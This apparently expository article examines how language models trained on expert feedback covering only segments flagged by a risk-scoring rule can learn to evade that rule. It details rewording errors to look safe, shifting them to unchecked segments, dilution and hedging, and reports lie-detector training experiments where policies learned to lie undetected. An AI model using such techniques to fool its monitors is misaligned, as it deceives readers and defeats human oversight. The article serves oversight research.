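# Evading the selection rule when human feedback covers only high-risk segments

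## What risk-targeted checking is, and what it would mean to evade it

Risk-targeted checking is a way of supervising an AI model whose outputs are too long for people to verify in full. The developer cuts each output into segments that can be checked separately, such as a claim, a paragraph or a block of code. An automatic procedure, the selection rule, gives every segment a risk score, and human experts check only the segments that score as risky. If the developer then trains the model on the experts' verdicts, the model gets risk-targeted feedback, which covers the risky segments and little or none of the rest. Such training may teach the model to make fewer errors, but it may also teach it to make errors that the rule does not select.

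Suppose a language model writes a research report with 40 factual claims, four of which are wrong, and the budget allows experts to check ten. This error rate is realistic. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims from 20 AI-written reports on venture-capital deals. They found 84.2% of the claims fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported, but 14 of the 20 reports still needed a correction.

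The budget is realistic too. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied the output of "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write long syntheses. One such report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single hard claim can take hours to settle. The researchers therefore had PhD-level specialists check a sample of 40 claims per report. The annotation, over several rounds, still took more than 400 expert-hours and yielded a test set of 621 claims. Working without assistance, the specialists reached only 60.8% accuracy on hidden claims with known answers, so even a segment that an expert has checked may be wrong. (Huang and colleagues were building a benchmark and trained no model on the verdicts.)

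A small number of random checks can easily miss rare errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the chance of missing every error as C(n−f, b) / C(n, b), where n is the number of claims, f the number of false ones, b the number of checks, and C(n, b) the number of ways to choose b items from n. With 40 claims and ten checks, this chance is 30% if four claims are false and 56% if two are. When four are false, the ten checks find one of them on average.

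Targeting expert checks at the claims most likely to be wrong is attractive because it could find more errors for the same money. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had a second AI judge re-examine claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. A physician who saw neither verdict found 27.3% of the disputed claims wrong, against 2.2% of a random sample of the undisputed ones. The disputed group held only eleven claims, so the first figure is very uncertain. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) likewise find that using a detector to choose what experts label can reduce the number of expert labels needed compared with random allocation, provided that the model does not adapt to the detector. It is uncertain whether that condition holds.

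### How ten of the forty claims reach an expert

Text must be split into segments before any can be selected for checking. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares splitting a text into sentences with having a language model extract single claims, and finds that scoring claims generally works better. But some text yields no claims, and the extraction instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) provide for this when a paragraph is purely vague or speculative. A segment's selection probability is the chance that it goes to a human checker, and this is zero for any statement left out during extraction.

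The risk score itself can come from several places:

- **Model uncertainty.** Bouchard and colleagues sample several more answers to the same prompt and measure how far each of them supports a given claim. The claim's confidence is the average of these values, and a claim below a set level counts as a likely error. An error that the model repeats in every sample will look safe.
- **A probe.** This is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On one 70-billion-parameter model the best probe reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.71 for a method based on disagreement between samples. (AUC is the chance that a random fabricated item scores above a random genuine one.)
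- **A second model acting as judge**, as in the cardiology study.
- **Topic or stakes.** Huang and colleagues grade each claim from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the report's thesis depends on it) and spend most checks on the upper grades.

A cut-off then determines which segments are checked. With a threshold, a person checks every segment above a certain risk. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for curating battery data, automatically accepts decisions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer, so the reviewer's workload depends on the scores. A stricter threshold raises recall, the share of wrong segments selected for checking, and usually also the false positive rate, the share of correct segments selected. With a fixed quota, the experts check the ten highest-scoring claims, whatever the scores are. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proves that, for a budget of B verifications, no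 policy has a higher expected number of hits than checking the B top-scoring items, though the proof takes the scores as given.

The difference between a threshold and a quota matters once a model trains on the results. A model that lowers the scores of all 40 claims can reduce the number of checks to zero under a threshold. With a quota, the experts always check ten claims, so a wrong claim goes unchecked only if ten others outrank it. Huang and colleagues set a quota for each grade of importance (in their example, 40% of checks for grade 5 and none for grade 1) and draw claims at random within each grade, with extra weight on those that an automatic checker has rejected.

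### How verdicts become training

Training needs one number per report, and the experts have produced ten verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use the following reward for long factual answers:

reward = F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·W

Here T is the number of claims, F the number that a verifier supports, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise; λ and μ set the weights. In their experiments an automatic verifier checked every claim. With ten human checks, the designer has to decide how to count the other 30 claims. If they count as correct, our report scores 38/41 on the first term when the experts find two of its errors, and 40/41 when they find none, the same as an error-free report. Another option is to have a cheaper judge assess the unselected material. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026),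 in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, simulate this with a low-cost labeller who prefers a plausible falsehood to the truth. There is no settled practice, and *VeriHarness* (2026), which judges long outputs claim by claim, leaves the conversion into a reward signal to future work.

Experts cannot judge as many outputs as training requires, so developers often use a reward model instead. It learns to score new outputs from pairs in which one output was preferred and the other rejected. If the labels favour errors that the selection rule misses, the reward model can learn that preference too.

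Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to produce outputs that score higher. On-policy methods use outputs that the policy itself samples as it learns. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common on-policy method, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

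Off-policy training uses a fixed set of outputs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers in such a set relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. The policy generates nothing during this training, so it has little opportunity to find phrasings outside the set.

KL regularization is a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the version before this stage of training. GRPO subtracts the penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, from the reward. A strong penalty keeps the policy near text that the reference model would plausibly have written, which limits how far it can drift towards odd wording that happens to escape selection.

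### What can lower the number of errors found

Say that before training the rule sends two of the four wrong claims to the experts, a recall of 50%. After training the experts find only one. Several different changes give that result:

| What the policy now does | Wrong claims in the report | Wrong claims found | Recall | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes fewer errors | 2 | 1 | 50% | No |
| Words the same errors so that they score as safe | 4 | 1 | 25% | Yes |
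| Makes its errors in segments that the rule passes over | 4 | 1 | 25% | Yes |
| Leaves risky content out | 2 | 1 | 50% | No, but true content may go too |
| Hedges risky content | 2 to 4 | 1 | 25–50% | Depends on what the reader takes away |

Evasion here means making an error less likely to be selected or flagged without removing it. In the two clear cases, the report is as wrong as before, and the rule does no better than choosing ten claims at random.

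Slight rewording can be enough to evade the check. A probe for fabricated citations has much less to detect when a false finding is introduced with "research has shown" than when it is credited to a named author and year. Cundy and Gleave report that their detector relied partly on an answer's syntax and that adversarial wording could fool it.

Most rules leave some claims unchecked, and errors can shift into those claims. The cardiology system tags each claim as a guideline fact or as specific to the patient, and it automatically treats the patient-specific ones as unverifiable. Under the example quotas of Huang and colleagues, claims of the lowest importance get no checks at all. If the importance grades are right, errors that shift into these trivial claims would do less harm than their number suggests.

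A policy can also evade checking by diluting its errors with true claims. If it adds 40 true claims to the text containing the four errors and the experts still check ten claims at random, the chance that they miss all four errors rises from 30% to 58%. Bańka and Chudziak measured this effect on artificial documents assembled from labelled claims. When each document had two errors and received five random checks, the share that passed rose from 22% at ten claims to 88% at 80. If the experts instead check the ten claims with the highest risk scores, adding ordinary true claims should not help. The added claims would have to be true but look risky enough to use up the ten checks.

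Omission and hedging are harder to classify. Leaving out a false claim removes the error, and a model that stays silent where it is likely to be wrong does what many users would want. The drawback is that true content can be lost as well. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding factual accuracy alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. Adding a reward for detail still left room for irrelevance. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. The verifier covered every claim, so these problems can arise without selective checking. They can also be avoided. When the reward combined accuracy, detail and relevance, the model's answers had a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower on average and contained 23% more detail.

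A hedge such as "the drug may reduce mortality" is honest if the evidence is mixed. If the evidence shows no effect, the hedge leaves the reader with much the same false belief as the flat claim would, and gives a checker less to refute. For this reason, Masimov and colleagues told their model not to hedge. Their system also had a loop that rewrote refuted claims until the verifier no longer refuted them. Of 59 distinct errors that the physician confirmed, the loop corrected 38 cleanly and turned eight into weaker, more defensible claims. But it also weakened 11 of 18 claims that were medically correct according to outside sources but lacked support in the reference documents. Because the loop rewrote finished answers and trained no model, these results show how claims can be changed to pass the verifier, but not what a policy would learn to do. Telling honest hedges from evasive ones requires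 judging whether the hedged sentence would still mislead a reader, which a count of refuted claims does not measure.

Recall can also fall without evasion. Suppose training removes one of the two errors that the rule used to catch and changes nothing else. The experts now find one of the three remaining wrong claims, so recall drops from 50% to 33%, even though none of those claims has become harder to select.

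### Goodhart's law, and evasion without intent

Cundy and Gleave quote Goodhart's law in its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The measure in this case is the number of errors that experts find, which (if the experts judge correctly) is a product:

errors found = errors made × recall

As long as recall holds steady, the count is a fair guide to accuracy. Training that rewards a low count favors both fewer errors and lower recall, and which of the two changed cannot be determined from the count alone. The outcome depends on how hard each is for the policy to change, and telling them apart requires information about the 30 unchecked claims, for instance from random checks.

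A policy can learn to evade the rule without any information about it or any goal of escaping it. Suppose GRPO samples eight versions of the report and all eight contain the same wrong claim. In one version, the phrasing happens to score just below the cutoff, so no expert sees the claim and that version earns more than the group's average. The update makes everything about that version slightly more likely, including the phrasing. Repeated over many prompts, this can teach the policy to make errors sound safe, even if it has never received a risk score or a list of the claims that experts checked. But this requires variation among the samples. If no version ever escapes selection, the updates have no evasion to reinforce, and they favour whichever versions got the claim right.

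Cundy and Gleave's experiments come close to this situation. They used their lie detector only to decide how simulated labellers would judge the training examples, never to penalise the policy directly, and some policies still learned to give deceptive answers that the detector missed. Their experiments judged whole answers rather than single claims. With single claims, selection would still shape the policy's habits through reward, but the signal for any one claim would be weaker because a report's reward also depends on 39 others.

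## When avoiding the check pays better than avoiding the error

Errors found equal errors made times recall, and this product also determines what a policy gains by changing either one. Take a single segment. Let e be the chance that it is wrong, s the chance that the selection rule picks it if it is wrong (the recall), and c the penalty for an error that an expert finds. If segments that nobody checks count as correct, then

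expected penalty = c·e·s

One step of training may shift e and s by small amounts, de and ds. The expected penalty then shifts by

c·(s·de + e·ds)

The term with de rewards the policy for making fewer errors. The term with ds rewards it for evading the selection rule, because the penalty also falls when the rule selects fewer of the policy's errors, even if they all stay in the text.

The accuracy term has s as a factor, so successful evasion weakens the pressure to be correct. Removing one error saves 0.75c on average at a recall of 0.75, 0.25c at a recall of 0.25, and nothing where the rule selects no segments. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version of the last case. Under five assumptions, including limited evaluation and effective optimisation, an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation does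 not cover. Accuracy also weakens the pressure to evade, because the evasion term has e as a factor and a policy that rarely errs gains little by hiding its errors.

In the 40-claim report from the previous section, suppose the rule is a good one and its ten checks catch three of the four errors. Training could then lead to either of two policies:

| Policy | Wrong claims | Recall | Errors found | Errors left for the reader |
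|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| Halves its errors | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps its errors and evades | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

The evading policy has the lowest penalty but leaves the reader with six times as many errors as the policy that improved. It only needs to make its risk scores uninformative to achieve this, because choosing ten of the 40 claims at random also gives a recall of 0.25 on average. The two trained policies would have equal penalties if recall for the evading policy were 0.375.

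Mixtures of the two do poorly in this example. Suppose a fixed amount of training effort can produce either result in the table, and half the effort produces half the change. Splitting the effort evenly leaves three errors at a recall of 0.5, so the experts find 1.5 of them. That is no better than full effort on accuracy and worse than full evasion. Under this assumption, errors and recall each fall in a straight line with the effort spent on them, so their product is always lowest when all the effort goes to one of them. A mixture can do better if evasion gets harder with each step.

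### What an unchecked segment earns

Counting unchecked segments as correct is only one option. More generally, let a segment earn u if nobody checks it, a if an expert checks it and finds it correct, and −c if an expert finds it wrong. With f for the false positive rate, the expected rewards are:

wrong segment: u − s·(u + c)

correct segment: u − f·(u − a)

Evasion pays for wrong segments whenever u is greater than −c, and for correct segments whenever u is greater than a. With a = 1 and c = 1, three choices of u give these results:

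| Reward for an unchecked segment | Gain from escaping a check if wrong | Gain from escaping a check if correct |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 (counts as correct) | 2 | 0 |
| u = 0 (counts for nothing) | 1 | −1 |
| u = −1 (counts as wrong) | 0 | −2 |

Giving no credit for unchecked claims only halves the reward for evasion. It also means that correct claims get credit only when they are checked, so a policy can get more reward by making its true claims look risky.

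Treating every unchecked claim as wrong removes the reward for hiding errors, but it also penalizes correct claims that go unchecked. In the example, seven of the ten checks fall on the 36 correct claims, so f is about 0.19 and a correct claim earns −0.61 on average. If the report's reward is the sum over its claims, the policy does best by writing as little as possible.

For any fixed value of u, being checked changes the reward for at least one kind of segment, unless a equals −c, in which case the reward is the same for right and wrong segments. The designer therefore has to make the weight of a check depend on how likely the check was, as importance weighting does.

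Leaving unchecked claims out of the reward and averaging over the ten checked ones does not help either. When a wrong claim drops out of the ten, another claim takes its place, and if that one is correct the total rises by a + c. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. They show that this kind of repair, dropping terms from the substitute so that it measures less but measures it well, usually fails to prevent reward hacking.

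Expert mistakes add another incentive to avoid checks. With u = a, a correct claim loses nothing from a check only if experts never reject true claims. If they reject one in ten, a correct claim's expected reward is 0.8 when checked and 1 when unchecked. Safe-sounding wording then raises the expected reward for all 40 claims, so the policy can learn it as a general habit without being able to tell its true claims from its false ones. The effect could be large, given how often the unaided specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues were wrong.

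### Rules that direct attention and flags that carry a penalty

So far the rule has only decided where experts look. A developer can also skip the expert and penalise the policy whenever an automatic monitor flags something. The expected penalty per segment is then

c·(e·s + (1 − e)·f)

In the 40-claim report, the policy now receives a penalty of c for each of the ten flags, although seven are on correct claims. If an expert checked the flagged claims first, the policy would be penalized only for the three real errors.

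The reward for lowering recall is c·e in both schemes. The penalising flag adds a reward for lowering the false positive rate, and wording that makes true claims look safe may well do the same for false ones. The penalising flag also weakens the reward for accuracy. Correcting a wrong claim lowers the expected penalty by only c·(s − f), or 0.56c instead of 0.75c in the example, because the corrected claim may still trigger a flag. A monitor that flagged true and false claims equally often would not reward accuracy.

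*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies direct penalties, where the policy loses reward when a probe or judge model flags its response. It defines monitor evasion as learning to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy. By that definition, a policy that only learns to avoid false alarms on its true claims is not evading the monitor, because the monitor becomes more accurate.

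A verifier can also check a flag before any penalty applies. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor reads an agent's complete record and writes a critique, and a fixed verifier tests the critique against the record. A critique that correctly exposes deception scores +c, a correct report of no deception scores 0, and anything else scores −c. The agent's payoff is its ordinary reward minus this score multiplied by a weight λ. A false alarm therefore does not lower the agent's payoff.

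While the monitor is still learning, the scoring can reward undetected deception. If the monitor misses a real deception, it scores −c, and subtracting λ times that score from the agent's reward gives the agent a bonus of λc. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees at equilibrium, where the monitor makes the best possible critique of every record and the bonus never arises. They try to approach that state by training the monitor faster than the agent.

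### Thresholds, quotas and competition for checks

When only claims that score above a threshold are checked, a policy can escape checks by lowering all its scores together, without knowing which claims are wrong. The incentive should be strongest for claims just above the threshold, because a small rewording is enough to bring them below it. *Strategic classification*, the study of how people respond to rules that score them, has a similar result. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to a decision threshold choose manipulation, which may fail, over improvement, which is reliable but takes more effort.

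When each report gets a fixed number of checks, only the ranking of its claims by risk score matters, so the policy has to lower the scores of its wrong claims in particular or raise the scores of correct ones. That is harder to learn because it requires a feature that distinguishes the policy's true claims from its false ones. But if a checked correct claim earns more than an unchecked one (a > u), a true claim that looks risky both earns the higher reward and takes up a check that might have found an error.

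A quota shared across several reports brings back part of the threshold's weakness. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight versions of a report with 320 claims in total, and experts check the 80 claims with the highest risk scores. A version that lowers all its risk scores shifts checks to the other seven and tends to earn a reward above the group's average, so training favours its style. Once every version has that style, the advantage disappears, and the experts still make 80 checks.

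Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, analysed a fixed audit budget. People report facts about themselves to an agency that allocates a benefit by score, and the agency can audit at most B of them. Someone caught lying loses the benefit, worth 1, and pays a fine c. If the benefit goes to everyone above a set score, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability, B divided by their number. (The agency always audits a provably false report.) Unequal audits would make some lies safer than others, so the agency should move audits towards those lies until all are equally risky.

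In this result, a report is "suspicious" if somebody with the same known characteristics could have gained by lying, however plausible the report looks. Rewording a report therefore cannot take a person out of the suspicious group. If any of our 40 claims could be false, the same principle would put all 40 in the group and give each a 25% chance of a check. A false claim would then earn 0.75 − 0.25c on average, so the fine c would have to be at least three times the benefit to make lying unprofitable. In this worst-case model, the agency has no estimate of who is likely to be lying, so a developer with a good risk score would give up real information by following it.

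A hard limit on checks also makes it difficult to decide where to use them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let a firm choose audit rates for each piece of information that applicants could fake. When applicants have several overlapping ways to cheat and the firm has a capped budget, finding the rates that deter the most cheating is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. If the firm instead pays a fixed price per unit of auditing, with no cap, the problem can be solved efficiently. The capped problem is hard because an applicant with two ways to cheat stops only when the firm audits both. Similarly, a policy that can reword its errors or move them to another part of the text may lose little when the rule blocks only one of these options.

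### Evaluators who see part of the behaviour

An expert who checks ten claims out of 40 sees only part of the output. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the general effects of training on feedback from people with such a partial view. It considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and the developer infers a reward from their choices, then trains a policy on that reward.

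In their model the evaluator sees only an observation of each behaviour, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The evaluator then tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of the full behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and observations that follow deterministically from the behaviour, the optimal policy maximises J_obs, the average value as it appears to the evaluator. The developer wanted the highest J, the average true value. The two are related by

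J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's behaviour and E⁻ the average amount of underestimation.

They name two ways in which a policy can go wrong in comparison with a truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation**: E⁺ is higher and so is J_obs. The policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification**: E⁻ is lower and so is J. The policy corrects an unfairly low impression, but pays for this with real value.

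By their main theorem, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. This follows from the equation above, because the first policy is higher on J_obs and lower on J, so it must have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. Li and colleagues quantify the same point. An inferior policy can look optimal only if the evaluation errs in its favour by at least as much as it loses in true value.

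A toy example shows when hiding pays. An agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success at both is worth 11, stopping after the drivers 1, and a failed CUDA installation −4. The agent can suppress error messages, and a failure hidden in this way is worth −4 − r, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. The evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability p_H, and so values this log at 1 − p_H·(5 + r). That beats a visible failure whenever

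p_H < 5/(5 + r)

Suppose r = 5, the installation has an even chance of working, and the evaluator has p_H = 0.2. Honest logging is worth 3.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth 1 but looks worth 5 to the evaluator, so RLHF selects it. Above p_H = 0.5, RLHF would select honest logging. When Lang and colleagues trained policies in a simulation of this example, the behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

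The evaluator's suspicion plays the same role for unchecked claims. If h is the probability that the evaluator gives to an unchecked claim being wrong, the claim's reward is u = a − h·(a + c). This stays above −c for any h below 1, so suspicion alone never makes evasion unprofitable. An extra penalty r for hidden errors makes it unprofitable once h exceeds (a + c)/(a + c + r). In our example, three of the evading report's 30 unchecked claims are wrong, so an accurate evaluator would have h = 0.1. With a = c = 1, r would have to be 18, and each unchecked claim would then earn −1, the same as an error that an expert had found. A penalty that large is equivalent to the u = −c rule and has the same drawbacks.

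Lang and colleagues also show that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, which they call unrealistic. The equivalent here would be for u to fall when the true error rate among unchecked claims rises. The developer could then tell that the policy as a whole had become worse. But if the developer updates u only between rounds of training, all eight versions in a GRPO group share the same u, and a version whose error goes unchecked still scores above one whose error an expert finds.

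Overjustification appears when the evaluator is too suspicious. In a second toy example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on verbose output, which the evaluator dislikes. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1, RLHF selects verbose output when the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log means success is below 30%. A report-writing policy could behave similarly when a exceeds u, for example by adding needless references so that experts look at its strongest claims.

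The theorem only partly fits risk-targeted checking. A rule that always picks the ten highest scores is deterministic, so it meets the condition on observations if the scores themselves do not vary. Random selection does not meet it. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, which in the limit also maximises apparent value. Their evaluators, however, compare whole behaviours and hold some belief about everything they did not see. Experts who judge single claims give no verdict on the rest, and the designer's choice of u takes the place of such a belief.

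#### Correcting for the limited view

If the trouble comes from treating a partial view as a full one, the developer could try to model what the evaluator believes and use that model to infer the true reward. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, some reward functions remain indistinguishable. They call the set of differences in total value that the feedback cannot reveal the ambiguity. It contains every difference that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under each belief the evaluator might hold.

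In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that gives a huge value to success with suppressed errors fits the feedback perfectly, and a policy trained on it would hide errors. In the verbose-output example, the feedback is enough to recover the correct reward up to a constant.

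Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four, while training with the correct belief model found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small mistake in the assumed beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward, but this guarantee does not extend to larger mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds that its own guarantee fails when the assumed model of beliefs does not cover the true one.

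When experts check only some of the claims in reports, a reward model trained on their verdicts can still learn something about a type of claim they rarely see, if the developer accounts for the rarity. But if they never see a type, their verdicts are equally consistent with those claims being usually right or usually wrong, and modeling the experts better would not show which is true.

### When a rule produces improvement and when it produces gaming

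An incentive to evade does not have to lead to evasion. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming the score. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features those actions raise.

Their example is a student with a test mark and a homework mark. One unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to each mark, while a unit spent cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 to that mark alone. Cheating and copying are therefore quicker ways to raise a single mark. But to replace one unit of studying, the student needs two-thirds of a unit of each, which is more effort in total. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that the student spends all their effort on studying. If cheating and copying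 added 5 instead of 3, replacing a unit of studying would take only 0.8 units in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study at all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test holds in general. If other actions can match the desired action's results with less effort, no rule that rewards higher feature values will produce the desired action. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features is enough to produce it.

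The result is discouraging for risk-targeted checking if the reward uses only the number of errors found. That number fits the model if each unit of effort cuts e or s by a fixed percentage. Suppose a unit of work on accuracy cuts errors by 20% and a unit of rewording cuts recall by 30%. About 0.63 units of rewording then lower the count as much as one unit of work on accuracy, so all the effort goes into rewording, however steeply the designer rewards a low count. But the reward can also include a measure that rewording cannot affect, such as verdicts on claims chosen without regard to their risk scores. Work on accuracy then improves both measures, as studying does, and no amount of rewording can replace it.

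Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model the choice as a comparison of expected costs. In their main example, an applicant needs one more point to qualify for a loan. Earning a credential costs 0.6, and overstating assets costs 0.2. Getting caught costs a further 2, counting the lost loan and a penalty. If the chance of detection is 0.05, overstating assets has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant does it. If the chance is 0.4, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at a detection chance of 0.2, where the expected loss from getting caught equals the 0.4 saved by overstating assets.

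In this model, the firm sets the chance of detection and the applicant cannot lower it, whereas a policy under a risk-based rule can do so through its wording. If a policy in the applicant's position lowered the chance from 0.4 to 0.05, faking would be worthwhile again unless the loss from detection rose from 2 to at least 8.

Heavier penalties would deter the applicant, but they are less useful against evasion. In the expression c·(s·de + e·ds), c multiplies both terms, so doubling it doubles the rewards for both accuracy and evasion. Heavier penalties may still help against a policy that has no easy way to evade, because they increase the reward for careful work. They also fall on true claims that experts wrongly reject. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm prefers harsh penalties and a low chance of detection when others suffer the harm of its false accusations, while a planner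 concerned with everyone's welfare prefers the opposite.

People can have more reason to improve when they face repeated encounters. In a single encounter, no rule can induce improvement if a unit of it costs more than a unit of gaming. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that when people care about later rounds and keep what they have learned, the effective cost of improvement is multiplied by 1 − βγ, where β represents foresight, γ represents the retention of gains, and both are below 1. If βγ is 0.72, people can still do better by improving even when improvement costs up to about 3.6 times as much as gaming. A policy that earns a separate reward for each report has no comparable reason to improve for the sake of later ones. Its gains in accuracy may well persist from one report to the next, but its habits of evasion may persist too.

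### Whether training finds the evasive outputs

All these results compare the best available options. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people optimise perfectly, and Lang and colleagues describe the optimum that RLHF would reach with unlimited data. Actual training can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples, and it stops well short of an optimum.

Depending on the reference model, the same reward can produce mostly correct answers on an easier fact and mostly evasion on a harder one. Suppose a false claim that escapes selection earns the same reward as a true one (u = a). At the exact optimum under KL regularization, each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), where β is now the coefficient of the KL penalty. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference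 model states a fact correctly in 20% of samples, wrongly in words that the rule misses in 2%, and wrongly in words that the rule catches in 78%. If β is small enough for the caught versions to vanish, 91% of the remaining outputs are correct. For a harder fact, with 1% correct and 5% wrong but missed, only 17% are correct.

Rare evasive outputs may never appear in training. If a suitable phrasing turns up in one sample out of 1,000, a GRPO group of eight samples has a 0.8% chance of containing it. Training on 1,000 prompts would produce about eight such groups, and the phrasing would spread only if those few updates carried over to other prompts. The payoffs do not determine how often a language model produces such phrasings or how readily it generalises from them, so experiments are needed to find the recall at which evasion takes over.

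## Experiments in which a detector chooses what experts label

Cundy and Gleave ran the closest direct test of whether training produces evasive answers. In their procedure, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a detector sends suspicious answers to expensive, reliable labellers, while cheap labellers who are easy to fool judge the rest. A language model then trains on the combined labels. The detector selects whole answers of a few sentences rather than single claims, but the model has the same two ways to avoid a penalty from the reliable labellers. It can give true answers, or false ones that the detector misses.

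### Data, detector and simulated labellers

Cundy and Gleave used three commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains a set of background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app has mistakenly recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave define a lie as any answer that the background facts directly contradict. The model therefore always has the truth available, whereas a model writing a research report often has to find it.

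The detector is a probe that reads the original model's activations at the end of an answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, which represent a small batch of expert labels, then set its threshold to reach the recall they wanted. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught roughly 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% of lies required flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

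No people took part in the labelling. A formula gave each answer a reward R, with the following values:

- 2 for a lie that the detector misses, because the cheap labeller likes it better than the truth;
- 1 for a truthful answer;
- −1 for a lie that the detector flags, because the expert recognises it.

The simulated labeller then chose the truthful answer over the lie with probability

exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

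A lie that passes the detector therefore wins 73% of comparisons with the truth, and a flagged lie wins 12%. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for flagged lies, but their formula gives 12%, and the follow-up study by Hollinsworth and colleagues also reports 12%.

The labels covered 58,500 pairs of answers. Cundy and Gleave first trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers, and used the result as the reference model. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs and then trained the policy to score well on it, sampling eight answers per prompt. For DPO, they trained the policy on the pairs directly. GPT-4o judged whether the policy's answers to new questions were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

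The detector ran only once, on the fixed set of answers, and never scored the policy's own answers during training.

### Lying when the detector misses enough

With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on the detector's recall. Cundy and Gleave report that once recall fell below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of the policy's answers were lies. Elsewhere in the paper they put the turning point for the same set-up at about 60%, so its exact position is uncertain. Policies on either side of it behaved very differently, as three of the runs show:

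| Training method | Detector recall during labelling | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, the Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers. The high-recall labels therefore made the policy more honest than the original model, even though an undetected lie still earned twice the reward of a truthful answer.

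These results would be less surprising if lying had paid on average. It did not. Suppose a policy lies without any ability to choose lies that pass, so that the detector catches a share r of them. Its expected reward per lie is

2·(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

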